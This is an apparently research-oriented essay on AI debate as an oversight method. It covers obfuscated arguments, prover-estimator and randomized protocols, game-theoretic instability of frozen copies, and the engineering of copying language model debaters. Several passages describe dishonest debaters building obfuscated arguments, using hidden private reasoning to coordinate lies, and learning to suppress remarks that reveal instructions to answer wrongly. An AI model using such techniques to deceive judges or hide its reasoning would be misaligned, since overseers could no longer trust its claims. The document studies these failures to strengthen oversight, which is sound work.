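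Each recorded answer reveals almost nothing about the secret, but over many answers the random variation averages out and the bias remains. Up to constant factors, a transcript of T steps reveals at least a fraction Δ²T of the secret, until most of it is revealed. (Holland and colleagues give the rate as ΔT in their discussion, but their theorem and proof give Δ²T.) With Δ just under 1/2,400, revealing most of the secret takes roughly six million steps.

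The theorem measures the information in the transcript, not whether anyone would notice or believe it. Holland and colleagues count the whole transcript as part of what the judge sees. Under the 2023 rules, though, a judge in a debate without an abort needs only the last bit, and a person who reads only that bit learns nothing from the pattern. The leak matters more if someone keeps the transcript for an audit or uses it to train another model. To learn from the pattern, a reader would also need to know roughly what the unbiased probabilities were. Selecting true evidence to suggest a cause, as Alice does in the bridge example, is probably the more serious risk with language models, but the theorem does not cover it.

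Holland and colleagues propose a further challenge, in which Bob may abort if Alice's reports over the last W steps have drifted in one direction, even when each report is acceptable by itself. The judge then samples human answers for all W steps and checks the total error. An honest Alice with a correct claim still wins at least 60% of the time. If she shifts every report by 1/(d√W) or more, she wins less than 1% of the time.

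This is a lot of work for the judge. Catching a bias of 1/(16d), the largest the first theorem covers, takes a window of W = 256 steps. For K = 1, the protocol then requires about 44 million samples at each step, or about 11 billion in total. Catching a bias half as large takes a window four times as long.

The check also detects only drift in one direction. Alice could raise her reports on odd steps and lower them on even ones to signal one value of the secret, and reverse the pattern to signal the other. Her errors would cancel out within the window, but a reader who knew the pattern could still recover the secret. Holland and colleagues claim only that the check limits the strategy they studied, not that it guarantees confidentiality.

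## Why consistent answers do not expose an obfuscated argument

Frozen copies make a dishonest debater commit to its answers in advance, so that the honest debater can attack whichever answer is false. This works only if the honest debater can find the false answer. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often build an argument in which neither side can find the false answer.

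An obfuscated argument is invalid because of a small number of flawed steps, but it has so many steps that spot checks will probably miss the flawed ones, and neither debater knows where they are. Both debaters may still know that the conclusion is wrong, perhaps because they have a sound argument for the opposite answer. But the honest debater can truthfully say only that any given step has a small chance of being false.

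Cross-examination doesn't help here because the dishonest debater doesn't need to change its story. Its copies can all define every term the same way and give the same answer about every step. The honest debater then has the precise, fixed argument that the rule was designed to extract, but still doesn't know which step to attack. Even if each debater knows everything the other knows, neither knows where the flaw is.

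The honest debater could ask a copy about the conclusion instead, as in Shah's example of the inventor. But even if the copy admitted the conclusion was false, the judge would learn only what the model believes, not what is wrong with the argument.

Irving and others had warned years earlier that debate might fail when the best play takes too much computation. The 2020 experiments added evidence that people arguing in ordinary language can deliberately create such situations.

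### A number with unknown factors

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The debaters disagree about whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself.

The honest debater says that it does, and relies on a primality test that can quickly show a number is not prime without finding its factors. To defend the test, the debater claims that a certain lemma is true, and that the lemma guarantees the test is right whenever it classifies a number as composite.

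The dishonest debater picks a number X and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

X is chosen so that the two claims seem equally likely to be false. The honest debater knows that at least one of them is false but cannot tell which.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) follows a similar example through further rounds. Whenever the honest debater challenges a range, the dishonest debater splits it into smaller ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The smaller prime factor of RSA-2048 lies below the number's square root, in a range of about 2¹⁰²⁴ numbers. If the dishonest debater halves the range each time, the honest debater has to choose the correct half about 1,024 times in a row to reach the factor. Guessing would almost never work, and any method for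 always choosing correctly could be used to factor the number.

If the honest debater questions frozen copies about these ranges, every copy will answer that the range contains no factor. The copies will therefore agree with one another, and their answers about small ranges will fit their answers about large ones. Their answers are like the table of fixed answers in the NEXP proof, with "no" in every entry. The honest debater could win by naming one wrong entry, which the judge could check with a single division, but finding that entry means factoring the number.

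The example assumes that neither debater can factor RSA-2048, which is less certain than it was in 2020. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher used the company's model Claude and idle graphics processors to factor the 896-bit number RSA-896, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). On 1 December the online tracker *Is RSA broken?* (2026) still listed RSA-2048 as unbroken and estimated that it was about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896 by the standard method. Four days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at both companies had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement does not name the affected systems or describe the methods, but Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume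 that anything using RSA was affected (quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Tsai, 2026). Nobody has publicly factored RSA-2048, but it would be rash to call the task infeasible. The example would work equally well with any other search too hard for both debaters.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this argument would cause trouble in a real debate, because the two sides' arguments look so different. The honest debater might persuade the judge that mistakes in a proof about a primality test are much easier to find than factors of a huge number. Failing to find a mistake would then be evidence that the proof is correct, while failing to find a factor would be little evidence that the number has none. One reader asked why the judge could not check every step of the honest argument.

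### One false leaf in four

A second construction uses only logic. To defend a false claim, F, a dishonest debater picks an unrelated statement, A, that has a 50% chance of being true, and claims that A is true and that A implies F. One of these two claims must be false, but a listener who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which.

The debater then defends each claim in the same way, using two more statements, B and C, that are also 50% likely to be true. Writing ⇒ for "implies", the claim A rests on two leaves:

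- B ⇒ A
- (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A

The claim A ⇒ F rests on two others:

- C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

In logic, "P implies Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. Since F is false, exactly one of the four leaves is false in every case:

| A | B | C | The false leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Either | True | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| True | Either | False | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| False | True | Either | B ⇒ A |
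| False | False | Either | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |

If A, B and C are independent, each leaf has a one in four chance of being the false one. The debater can split every leaf again with a new statement. A true leaf splits into two true claims, and a false leaf into one true claim and one false one, so the number of leaves doubles but only one is false. After ten levels there are 1,024 leaves, and after twenty about a million.

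Copies of the dishonest debater can say that all the leaves are true without contradicting themselves, because all four leaves in the table would be true if A and F were both true. Their answers describe a situation that is possible, so asking the copies what they mean or what follows from what will not reveal that the description is false.

Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe for building an obfuscated argument in ordinary language. The debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The sub-claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer if the judge accepts it. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to make a false answer easy to defend.

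As far as the researchers could tell, the obfuscation technique worked for all the physics questions they had been studying. They published argument trees for problems about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string, and found no easy way to locate the flaws except by examining every node. At the early branches, it was unclear which half contained the mistake. This is good evidence that the technique can confuse capable people, but it does not show how often the technique would defeat an expert. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically.

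### Why a sound argument can look the same

A judge who rules against any large argument that might hide a flaw would also reject honest arguments. These can be long too, with many steps that all have to be right, and a dishonest debater can claim that one of the steps is probably wrong without saying which. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater trusts and the other doesn't. Checking individual steps is unlikely to help, because all the steps in the honest argument are correct and so are almost all the steps in the dishonest one.

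Barnes and Christiano drew partial trees for two honest physics arguments. Each tree had around 30 nodes with less than half of it filled in. The largest disagreement over any leaf's probability was between 96% and about 100%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. Such small differences compound in a long argument. If 30 independent steps each have a 96% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only about 29%.

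A judge might also be suspicious of an argument that does not match how the debater reached the conclusion, even when the conclusion is true. An expert may have reached it through intuitions that a layperson has no reason to trust, and would then have to construct a longer argument without them.

One reader suggested that the honest debater should start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. A member of the team agreed that this was the obvious next step but worried that the honest debater's reasons might be hard to defend. For example, an expert who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach to a problem will get messy and another will be cleaner. That feeling could be reliable even though the expert has no argument for it that a judge could follow. Questioning copies of the expert would show only that the feeling is stable.

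### Why polynomial-time debaters reach only MA

The earlier results, PSPACE for ordinary debate and NEXP with frozen copies, suggested that a judge could trust an enormous argument after seeing one small part of it. This relied on the honest debater choosing the right part. If the debater can't do that, the judge can trust an argument only if random checks would probably find a flaw if the argument were wrong. So the argument must be small, or robust enough that it fails only when many steps are wrong.

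Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters work in polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, the class of questions for which a checker can verify a short proof with the help of coin tosses. They offered this as an analogy rather than a theorem about every possible protocol. MA still falls far short of NEXP, because the debaters cannot write down or search an argument with exponentially many steps.

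A reader asked why the debaters could not write out their whole arguments at the start, in language the judge understands, and then quote from each other's text. If Honest says a passage has no support, Dishonest has to point to the sentences that support it. The team member who replied thought this was close to how they would run debate in practice, but that it would work only when the whole argument is short enough to write down. Debate with that limit corresponds to the complexity class MA. Doubly-efficient debate also requires one side to write everything out. Barnes and Christiano add that if the developer has the resources to check that much text, a model trained to imitate a human checker could read both arguments without any debate.

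Restricting debate to short arguments leaves out a lot of expert knowledge. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in many answers even when they could not, in a reasonable time, write an argument that a layperson could check step by step. This limits what debate can verify, even if the expert never contradicts themselves.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

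The protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* no longer requires the honest debater to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then says whether Bob's estimate for a sub-claim is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she has the direction right, and loses if she has it wrong.

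Suppose Alice lists ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 when it is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average she gets

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

If all ten sub-claims are true and Alice knows it, she gains 0.1 every time. Her knowledge now affects her score, whereas consistent answers would look the same whether or not she knew.

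An honest Alice's gain shrinks as the number of sub-claims grows. With 1,000 sub-claims, Bob could give each a 99.9% chance of being true while insisting that one of them is false, and Alice would gain only 0.001. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if the combined answer is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε. A claim that needs all of its *q* sub-claims to be true has ρ = *q*, so a long chain of essential steps is very unstable.

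Majority votes can be much more stable. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4 however many studies there are.

Without stability, an honest Bob can still beat a dishonest Alice, but an honest Alice may lose as well. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider this acceptable for safety because the protocol then gives no answer rather than a false one. They add that the protocol would not be very useful if stability failed for a large share of the questions that matter.

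The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it builds his strategy by a procedure that nobody could run, because it needs access to the true answers. The bound on Bob's computation also contains a factor of 2³ᑫ, which is about 33,000 for five sub-claims and over a billion for ten. A July 2026 revision corrected an error that an earlier definition of stability had caused in the main theorem.

In a forum discussion of the protocol, a researcher who had run the human experiments praised the technical work but argued that it should not much change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. The original problem was distinguishing a sound but fragile argument from an obfuscated one, and the protocol rejects both. The researcher did not think it solved the examples from 2020. Another participant thought the result should change many people's views, because it suggests that the difficulty is getting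 sound arguments accepted rather than getting false ones rejected.

The critic seems right about the original problem, although being able to reject false arguments safely is still valuable. How much is lost depends on how often honest debaters can find a stable argument. The critic also thought it plausible that the honest side in 2020 had used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. For mathematical claims, which usually need every step to be right, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-checked proofs instead.

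### Picking a sub-claim at random

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. Alice divides the claim into sub-claims and answers each. She loses immediately if these answers do not add up to her original answer, or if the original answer is too sensitive to mistakes in them. Otherwise, Bob picks one sub-claim at random, according to calculated probabilities, and they repeat the process with that sub-claim. After *d* rounds, a person judges the last sub-claim.

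The measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity, which is equivalent to the ρ in prover-estimator debate. To calculate it, Bob gives each sub-claim a weight so that any set of mistakes that could change the answer has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest sum of the weights that satisfies this is ρ. Bob then picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight, which gives him at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one if Alice's answer is wrong.

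In one example, Alice says that two thirds of a set of research papers support her claim. If most of the papers do not, she must be wrong about at least a quarter of those she listed as supporting it, so Bob has at least a 25% chance of finding a false sub-claim by picking one of them at random. If she had said that 50 out of 99 papers support it, a single mistake would overturn the majority. Bob would have to check all 50, so under a limit of ρ = 4 Alice would lose for making such a sensitive argument.

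The consistency check is necessary, but it ensures only that if Alice's answer to a claim is false, at least one of her answers to its sub-claims is false too. Bob has to find that false answer by chance. Over *d* rounds, he has a probability of at least ρ⁻ᵈ of reaching an answer that the judge can see is false.

For ρ = 2 and *d* = 10, the guaranteed chance of catching a wrong answer in one run is

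2⁻¹⁰ = 1/1,024 ≈ 0.1%.

If Alice is honest, knows the answers and has a stable argument, she never loses, so a single loss shows that at least one of these is false. Repeating the debate about 3,070 times gives a 95% chance of catching a wrong answer, and repeating it about 4,700 times gives a 99% chance.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how the argument is structured. In the logic construction, each claim rests on two others that must both be true, which also gives ρ = 2. Ten levels produce 1,024 leaves, only one of them flawed, so the protocol does no better than checking a leaf at random. If each claim instead rests on a majority vote of 99 sub-claims, and Alice says that all 99 are true, at least 50 must be false to change the result, so ρ is just under 2. With ten levels, the full tree has about 9 × 10¹⁹ leaves, but Bob's chance of catching a wrong answer is still at least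 1 in 1,024.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better on these arguments if it can learn about human judgement only by asking for individual judgements. In their proof, the checker has the whole argument tree and can ask Alice any number of questions. The proof compares two situations between which human judgements differ on a few leaves, enough to change the final answer, while Alice follows the same strategy in both. The checker can't distinguish the situations from her answers until it asks for a human judgement on one of those leaves. Questioning frozen copies that all answer from one fixed table doesn't help it distinguish them either.

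With ρ = 2 and *d* = 10, a checker that is right 95% of the time needs at least 922 judgements, including any that the honest debater predicts instead of asking a person. Li and colleagues leave open whether a different protocol could get below this limit by exploiting the dishonest debater's limited computing power.

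## Incentives and unstable play when copies must agree

Frozen copies give a dishonest debater two conflicting aims. One is to keep its opponent from predicting which reading of "the iceberg" it will use, since that would reveal which step to attack. The other is to have all its copies give the same reading. But the opponent is a copy of the same model, so whatever helps the debater's copies agree also helps the opponent predict them. Barnes and colleagues called this "obviously weird" and worried that it might cause strange or unstable behaviour in training. They suspected that the game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies where neither side could gain by changing its own.

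### Rock-paper-scissors in teams of two

Their example is a game of rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of each other. A team loses if its members play different moves, and teammates cannot coordinate without the other team knowing. We can work through the example by scoring a win as 1 point, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, and by counting it as a draw if both teams fail to match.

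Suppose Alice's team settles on rock. Bob's team can work this out and plays paper. Alice's team then does better with scissors, Bob's team replies with rock, and the cycle never ends. In the ordinary game, a player can avoid this by choosing each move at random with probability one third. But two teammates who do this separately match only a third of the time. If Bob's team always plays rock, it wins on average seven games in nine, draws one and loses one. Alice's team therefore loses an average of two thirds of a point per game, and no other probabilities do much better.

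A short argument shows that no pair of strategies is stable. Let *M* be the chance that Alice's two players match. If Bob's team settles on one move, the average score of Alice's team over the three moves he could pick is

*M* − 1.

This is negative unless her players always match, so at least one of Bob's moves beats them on average. Because her players choose separately, they can always match only by playing one fixed move every time, and Bob's team can beat that move. Each team therefore has a winning reply to every strategy the other can use. In an equilibrium, both teams would be playing their best replies, so both would have a positive average score, which is impossible in a zero-sum game.

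This argument treats each team as one player who can change both moves together. If each of the four players could change only their own move, everyone choosing at random with equal odds would be an equilibrium. But suppose both of Alice's players choose rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. They match 37.5% of the time instead of 33.3%, and gain about 0.04 points per game against opponents who still use equal odds. In debate, one model produces all of a debater's copies, so training can change their behavior together in this way.

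### A player who forgets

A debater and its frozen copies act like one forgetful player, so results on games with imperfect recall apply to them. A finite game always has an equilibrium if its players forget nothing and may choose at random. Wichardt (2008), in *Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall*, described a game with imperfect recall that has no equilibrium in behavioural strategies, where a player randomises separately at each decision.

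Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, turn the counterexample into a penalty shoot-out. The shooter chooses left or right before the whistle, forgets the choice, and chooses again just before kicking. The shot can succeed only if the two choices match, in which case the goalkeeper has to guess the side. If the keeper knows the shooter's strategy, the best average payoff the shooter can guarantee is 0. If the shooter knows the keeper's strategy, the shooter can always get at least 1. They prove that a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium exactly when these two numbers are equal. Here they differ by 1, so whatever strategies the players use, at least one player can gain half a point or more by changing strategy.

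The equilibrium returns if one coin toss decides both of the shooter's choices. Teammates can do something similar without talking to each other if they use a shared clock to seed the same random number generator, as the lecture notes *15-888 Computational Game Solving* (2021) suggest. But teams may be unable to coordinate this way if their opponents can see the source of randomness, according to *Towards convergence to Nash equilibria in two-team zero-sum games* (Kalogiannis, Panageas and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2021). The 2020 debate design rules out secret signals. Allowing them would restore the equilibrium, but would also let a dishonest debater hide its faults from the opponent.

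Some games with forgetful players have an equilibrium, so imperfect recall alone doesn't prove that debate lacks one. Deciding whether a particular game has one is hard, even for two-player zero-sum games. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) identifies a class of imperfect-recall games for which the exact conditions for an equilibrium are known.

### A debate with no equilibrium

The four-cell computation used earlier to explain the NEXP proof is small enough to check. Alice has to defend the false claim that cell 4 ends as 0 rather than 1. She can do this with one false entry in any of five places after the starting row: cell 2 or 4 at step 1, cell 3 or 4 at step 2, or cell 4 at step 3. Bob names one entry for the judge to check.

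If Alice knows how likely Bob is to name each of the five entries, she can put the fault in the one he is least likely to name, and he catches her at most 20% of the time. If Bob knows how Alice's copies will answer, he can name the faulty entry, and with ten copies answering each question, she escapes at most 0.3% of the time. In an equilibrium, each would be making the best reply to the other, so Alice would have to win at least 80% of the time and also at most 0.3%. This is impossible, so no equilibrium exists and the 2020 suspicion is correct for this small debate. The earlier proof still holds because it assumes that Bob knows how Alice's copies will answer.

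The instability comes from making Alice defend a false answer. If she can choose her answer, she can say 1 and have her copies report the true table. She then wins whatever Bob does, so neither can gain by changing strategy.

### What this means for self-play

Self-play might never settle on one way of lying. The dishonest side could adopt one reading, then switch to another once the honest side learned to attack the first. In rock-paper-scissors, a developer can handle such a cycle by averaging the strategies used over time. In debate, a debater's copies would contradict each other if each drew its answer separately from that average. The developer could instead pick one saved version of the model for all of a debater's copies in a given debate, but would have to keep the choice secret from the opponent.

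In a similar team game, teammates pay a penalty unless they choose the same side of a coin. Kalogiannis and colleagues proved that four standard learning methods fail to settle at this game's equilibrium, even when they start close to it, and designed another method that can settle under certain conditions. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues showed in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) that finding an equilibrium with two players on each side is as hard as finding one in games that are not zero-sum. No efficient method is known for either problem. They offer this difficulty as an explanation of why natural learning methods fail.

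These two papers are about equilibria in which each player can change only their own move. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) showed that such equilibria also exist in games with forgetful players, by treating a player's separate decisions as if different selves made them. Training could therefore settle even where no equilibrium exists between whole teams. But the equilibrium it reaches can be very bad for the team, like the equal odds that leave teammates matching only a third of the time.

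Self-play could still teach honesty. If the honest answer beats every lie in the cycle, a model that can choose its answer should do better by leaving the cycle. But a developer who assigns sides can't assume that training will settle at an equilibrium, since there may not be one. Kenton and colleagues looked for cycles in their debate training by matching saved versions of each debater against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. They had cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value for stability, and they found no clear cycling. Their debates had no frozen copies, so neither side had to keep its copies consistent.

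### Delay and forced draws

A dishonest debater who is unlikely to win may still be able to force a draw. If a draw counts as half a win, a debater with a 10% chance of winning raises its expected score from 0.1 to 0.5 by making sure the judge can't decide. Cross-examination may give it more ways to do this. Barnes and colleagues expected that if this was a real problem, they could find strategies that exploited it and then change the rules to stop them. The penalty that Barnes and Christiano later introduced discourages some delays, but it applies only to the debater who chooses the next sub-claim, so it doesn't deter a debater from having its copies give unhelpful answers.

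Delay can also help a debater who knows when the debate will end. In *How should AI debate be judged?*, the forum user abramdemski (2020) pointed out that nobody can challenge a claim made in the last round, and that a claim made one round earlier has to survive only one challenge. One remedy would be to end the debate at random, with the same probability after every round. Christiano replied that a judge with no rounds left should accept only what is self-evident, and should prefer "I don't know but I suspect X" to "definitely X". This rule removes the reward for a bold final claim, but a debater playing for a draw may be content to leave the judge unsure.

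In the worst case, the dishonest debater always has another convincing reply. The forum post *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* originally proposed non-zero-sum scoring as a defence against this. After a discussion with Rohin Shah, its author conceded that a judge facing such a debater could not tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one. Shah suggested assuming that convincing dishonest replies can't always be found. The author preferred the weaker assumption that they are harder to find during training.

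There is little evidence on draws in training. Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in some preliminary debate runs, which did no better than training without a critic. They don't report whether the debaters learned to play for a draw.

### Telling the judge that one debater is honest

The judge assumes that one debater is completely honest. Barnes and colleagues knew the assumption could be false, but argued that this didn't affect optimal play. If a judge who makes this assumption prefers an honest debater to any dishonest one more than half the time, honesty is the best strategy, regardless of how the judge would choose between two liars.

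It does matter in training, because both debaters may lie at first. In the thread that abramdemski started, Christiano discussed a similar assumption, that a debater could have defended any unchallenged claim. He agreed that this would be false early in training, but expected debaters to learn to challenge false claims, so that their opponents would eventually have to be honest. Even then, an unchallenged claim would show only that neither debater expected to gain much by challenging it.

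Concessions can also mislead the judge. Under the rules, judges were to assume that they would probably have accepted a conceded objection if it had been debated. But suppose an honest debater has an 88% chance of winning the debate after conceding a minor objection and an 85% chance after contesting it. They should concede, even though they would probably have won the argument over the objection. Barnes and colleagues were "pretty sure" that their instruction was wrong, but it was difficult to replace because the meaning of a concession depends on when debaters concede, which in turn depends on how they expect the judge to interpret it.

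Vanessa Kosoy, another participant in the thread, suggested that judges give their honest opinion. She proposed making up for sparse feedback early in training by first training the model on human debates, or by giving it other data about how people behave. abramdemski saw a problem if one debater answers first and the other must give a different answer. By the end of training, the first answer will usually be better, and a judge who knows this may overlook weak arguments for it. Hiding the order from the judge would help, unless the debaters found a way to argue about who had answered first.

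Two copies of one model may give the same answer if they answer at the same time, and the judge then has nothing to choose between. Shah suggested drawing new answers until the two differ, or rewarding variety at first and gradually removing the reward.

In the Google DeepMind experiments, the judge decided only whether the first debater's solution was correct, and it didn't need to assume that either debater was honest. The developers would keep that solution and discard the rest of the debate, so Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie. But they need both debaters to try to win, because two debaters working together could fool the judge.

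### Rewarding a debater for lying less

Reinforcement learning usually improves a model in small steps, and each step has to increase the reward a little. Barnes and colleagues worried that a judge might reliably prefer complete honesty to dishonesty without preferring a little dishonesty to a lot. If Alice tells five lies in a debate and Bob tells one, a judge who expects one debater to be honest has no clear way to choose between them. Alice might then gain nothing by cutting her lies from five to two, and training might never lead her to complete honesty.

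A reader replied that the worse liar would tend to be caught first. Suppose Bob can expose a lie by Alice in 20% of rounds, Alice can independently expose a lie by Bob in 10%, and the first debater caught loses. Alice is caught first about 64% of the time, Bob is caught first about 29% of the time, and both are caught in the same round about 7% of the time. Alice would do better if she told fewer lies that Bob can expose, so she has a reason to improve even if she doesn't become completely honest.

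Cross-examination works only if judges penalise small lies. It also rewards Alice for avoiding lies that Bob can expose, which she could do by lying more subtly. Frozen copies should help by letting Bob expose more lies.

The judge's verdicts may also be a poor training signal. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train a critic, rewarding it when it led the judge to the right verdict on a solution. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when rewarded for that directly. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy or too hard to change.

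## Making frozen copies of language model debaters

Human debaters can't be copied, so they had to use backtracking or teammates instead of frozen copies. Software can return a language model to an earlier point in a debate mostly by saving text, because the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) normally don't change during a debate, and between calls the model keeps only what the software puts back into its input.

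Nobody appears to have published a language model debate in which frozen copies are questioned, so the design choices have to be worked out from the 2020 rules and similar experiments.

### What a snapshot has to contain

To restart a debater from the moment it made a statement, the developer needs:

- the exact version of the weights
- the whole input as the debater saw it, including its instructions, its assigned side and the transcript up to that statement
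- any private reasoning the debater still had access to
- the results of any tools it had used, and any notes it kept outside the transcript, as they stood at the time
- the sampling settings, which control how much randomness goes into the choice of each word

The judge's transcript is not enough to rebuild a debater's input. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), each debater saw a version of the transcript with its own arguments first and had a private scratchpad. A copy given the judge's transcript would start from different text than the original debater did.

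If a copy repeats a web search, it may get different results, and a notes file may contain entries from later rounds. The copy should therefore receive the saved search results and the old version of the notes.

Each copy should get a new random seed, the number that starts the random generator. Ten copies with the same seed would tend to give the same answer, so asking repeatedly would reveal nothing more than asking once. With new seeds, even honest copies can give different answers by chance, which complicates any test for contradictions.

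A debater sometimes consists of more than one model. In their main experiments, Khan and colleagues had the debater write 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. A copy that writes only one answer is therefore a weaker debater than the one that made the original statement. Copying the whole procedure would take about 16 times as much computation per answer.

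### Branching or removing later messages

In branching, the software saves the debater's state after a statement and later starts a separate continuation from there, with the question as the next message. The simpler method is to cut off the finished transcript right after the statement. For a model with fixed weights, no tools and no private reasoning, both methods produce the same input.

Deletion and branching differ when the debater works as an agent over a long task. The software may summarise old messages to save space, and a summary written in round four can describe a claim from round one in light of later events. Deleting the later messages doesn't remove their influence on the summary. Branching avoids this problem, but the developer has to record everything while the debate is running. Researchers who rent a model from a company may be unable to record everything, because they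 can't save the weights and may not see all of the private reasoning. Deletion works on any stored transcript, even if nobody had planned to question the debaters.

A developer can also delete the whole debate, not just the later messages. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes cross-examination as letting a debater erase its opponent's memory of the current debate and ask it to commit to whether a proposition is true or false. The answer then goes back into the main debate. Without the debate, the copy no longer knows which side it was defending, like Shah's inventor with no memory of the sales pitch.

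This should work well for a factual question, such as whether a floating object displaces its own weight of water. It works badly for resolving ambiguity, because a copy whose context lacks the sentence about the iceberg cannot explain what that sentence meant. If the questioner pastes the sentence back in, the copy may infer that someone is disputing it. For questions about what a statement meant, the copy's context should keep everything up to and including that statement.

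### Whether to keep private reasoning

The 2020 rule requires a copy of the debater as it was directly after writing, which suggests that the copy should keep the debater's reasoning. An honest debater may have decided in its reasoning that "displacement" covers both the ice and the air below the waterline. Copies without that reasoning would have to guess what the word covers, and might disagree.

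A dishonest debater could use the same space to plan. It might write, "If anyone asks, the iceberg means only the ice." All its copies would then give the same reading, which the opponent could attack. A plan to switch readings depending on the attack would not help the copies.

The more serious problem is hidden reasoning, because the NEXP proof does not allow debaters to keep secrets from their opponents. In their 2026 debate training, Kenton and colleagues hid each debater's reasoning from both the opponent and the judge, and did not limit its length. A lying debater could use this reasoning to note privately where the false step is, and its copies could use the note to coordinate.

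Showing the debater's reasoning to the questioner would remove the secret, but it would also give the debater a reason to keep plans out of its reasoning. When Kenton and colleagues told a debater to answer wrongly, it sometimes revealed the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". A debater that lost debates because of such remarks would probably learn to stop writing them.

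The software should also handle private reasoning the same way for live debaters and their copies. If it discards a live debater's private reasoning at the end of each turn, the debater in round three no longer has the definitions it worked out in round one. A copy that still has them could contradict the live debater without either being dishonest.

### Questions that reveal what happened later

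Even with a perfect snapshot, a copy can learn about the later debate from the question it is asked. If the question is "You now say the air doesn't count, so what did you mean in round one?", the copy learns what the live debater has since said. A label or technical term first used in a later round can reveal nearly as much.

Being asked at all is also a clue. Suppose a round contains four claims, each equally likely to come under attack. If the questioner asks only about the claim it means to attack, every copy that receives a question knows that its claim is the one in dispute. Now suppose the questioner always asks about that claim and also asks about each of the other three with probability *p*. The chance that a claim is under attack, given that someone has asked about it, is

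1 / (1 + 3*p*).

This is 100% when *p* is 0, 40% when *p* is one half, and 25% when *p* is 1. The question gives the copy information unless *p* is 1, so the questioner should ask about every claim, disputed or not.

Developers could test whether a question's wording reveals which claim is in dispute by giving the snapshot and the question to another model and asking it to identify the claim. If the model is right more than a quarter of the time, the wording reveals some information about the claim.

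### What the questioning costs

Asking about everything adds up quickly. In a debate with four rounds, four claims per round and ten questions per claim, each side has to answer

4 × 4 × 10 = 160 questions,

or 320 for both sides. In the structured format, a debater writes claims, then objections, then replies to objections, which comes to only 12 messages over four rounds.

Reusing stored computation saves much of this. When a language model reads a text, it computes intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word), and the software can store these and reuse them in any later call that begins with the same text. A debater writes all four of its claims for a round at once, so one snapshot can serve for all 40 questions about them.

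The table gives rough estimates for snapshots of 2,000 tokens and questions and answers of 50 tokens each. It uses the prices one team paid in 2026 to train debaters built on a 30-billion-parameter model, which were $0.12 per million tokens read and $0.30 per million written. Each training step of 512 debates cost that team about $2.50, including the updates to the model.

| Questioning in 512 debates | No reuse | With reuse |
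|---|---|---|
| Copies answer at once | $43 | $4 |
| Copies first reason for 500 tokens | $67 | $29 |

The figures exclude the compute needed to write the questions and train on the answers. Reuse cuts the tokens read per debate from 656,000 to 32,000, but it doesn't reduce the number of tokens the copies write. If the copies reason before answering, questioning them takes more than ten times as much compute as the debates themselves, even with reuse. Short answers without reasoning take much less, but copies that don't reason may accidentally contradict each other more often.

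Stored results take up memory and are valid only for the same weights and the same opening text. Deleting private reasoning from the middle of a transcript means recomputing everything after it. But a developer who uses debate only for training, as Google DeepMind does, needs compute for the questioning only during training.

### Training with copies

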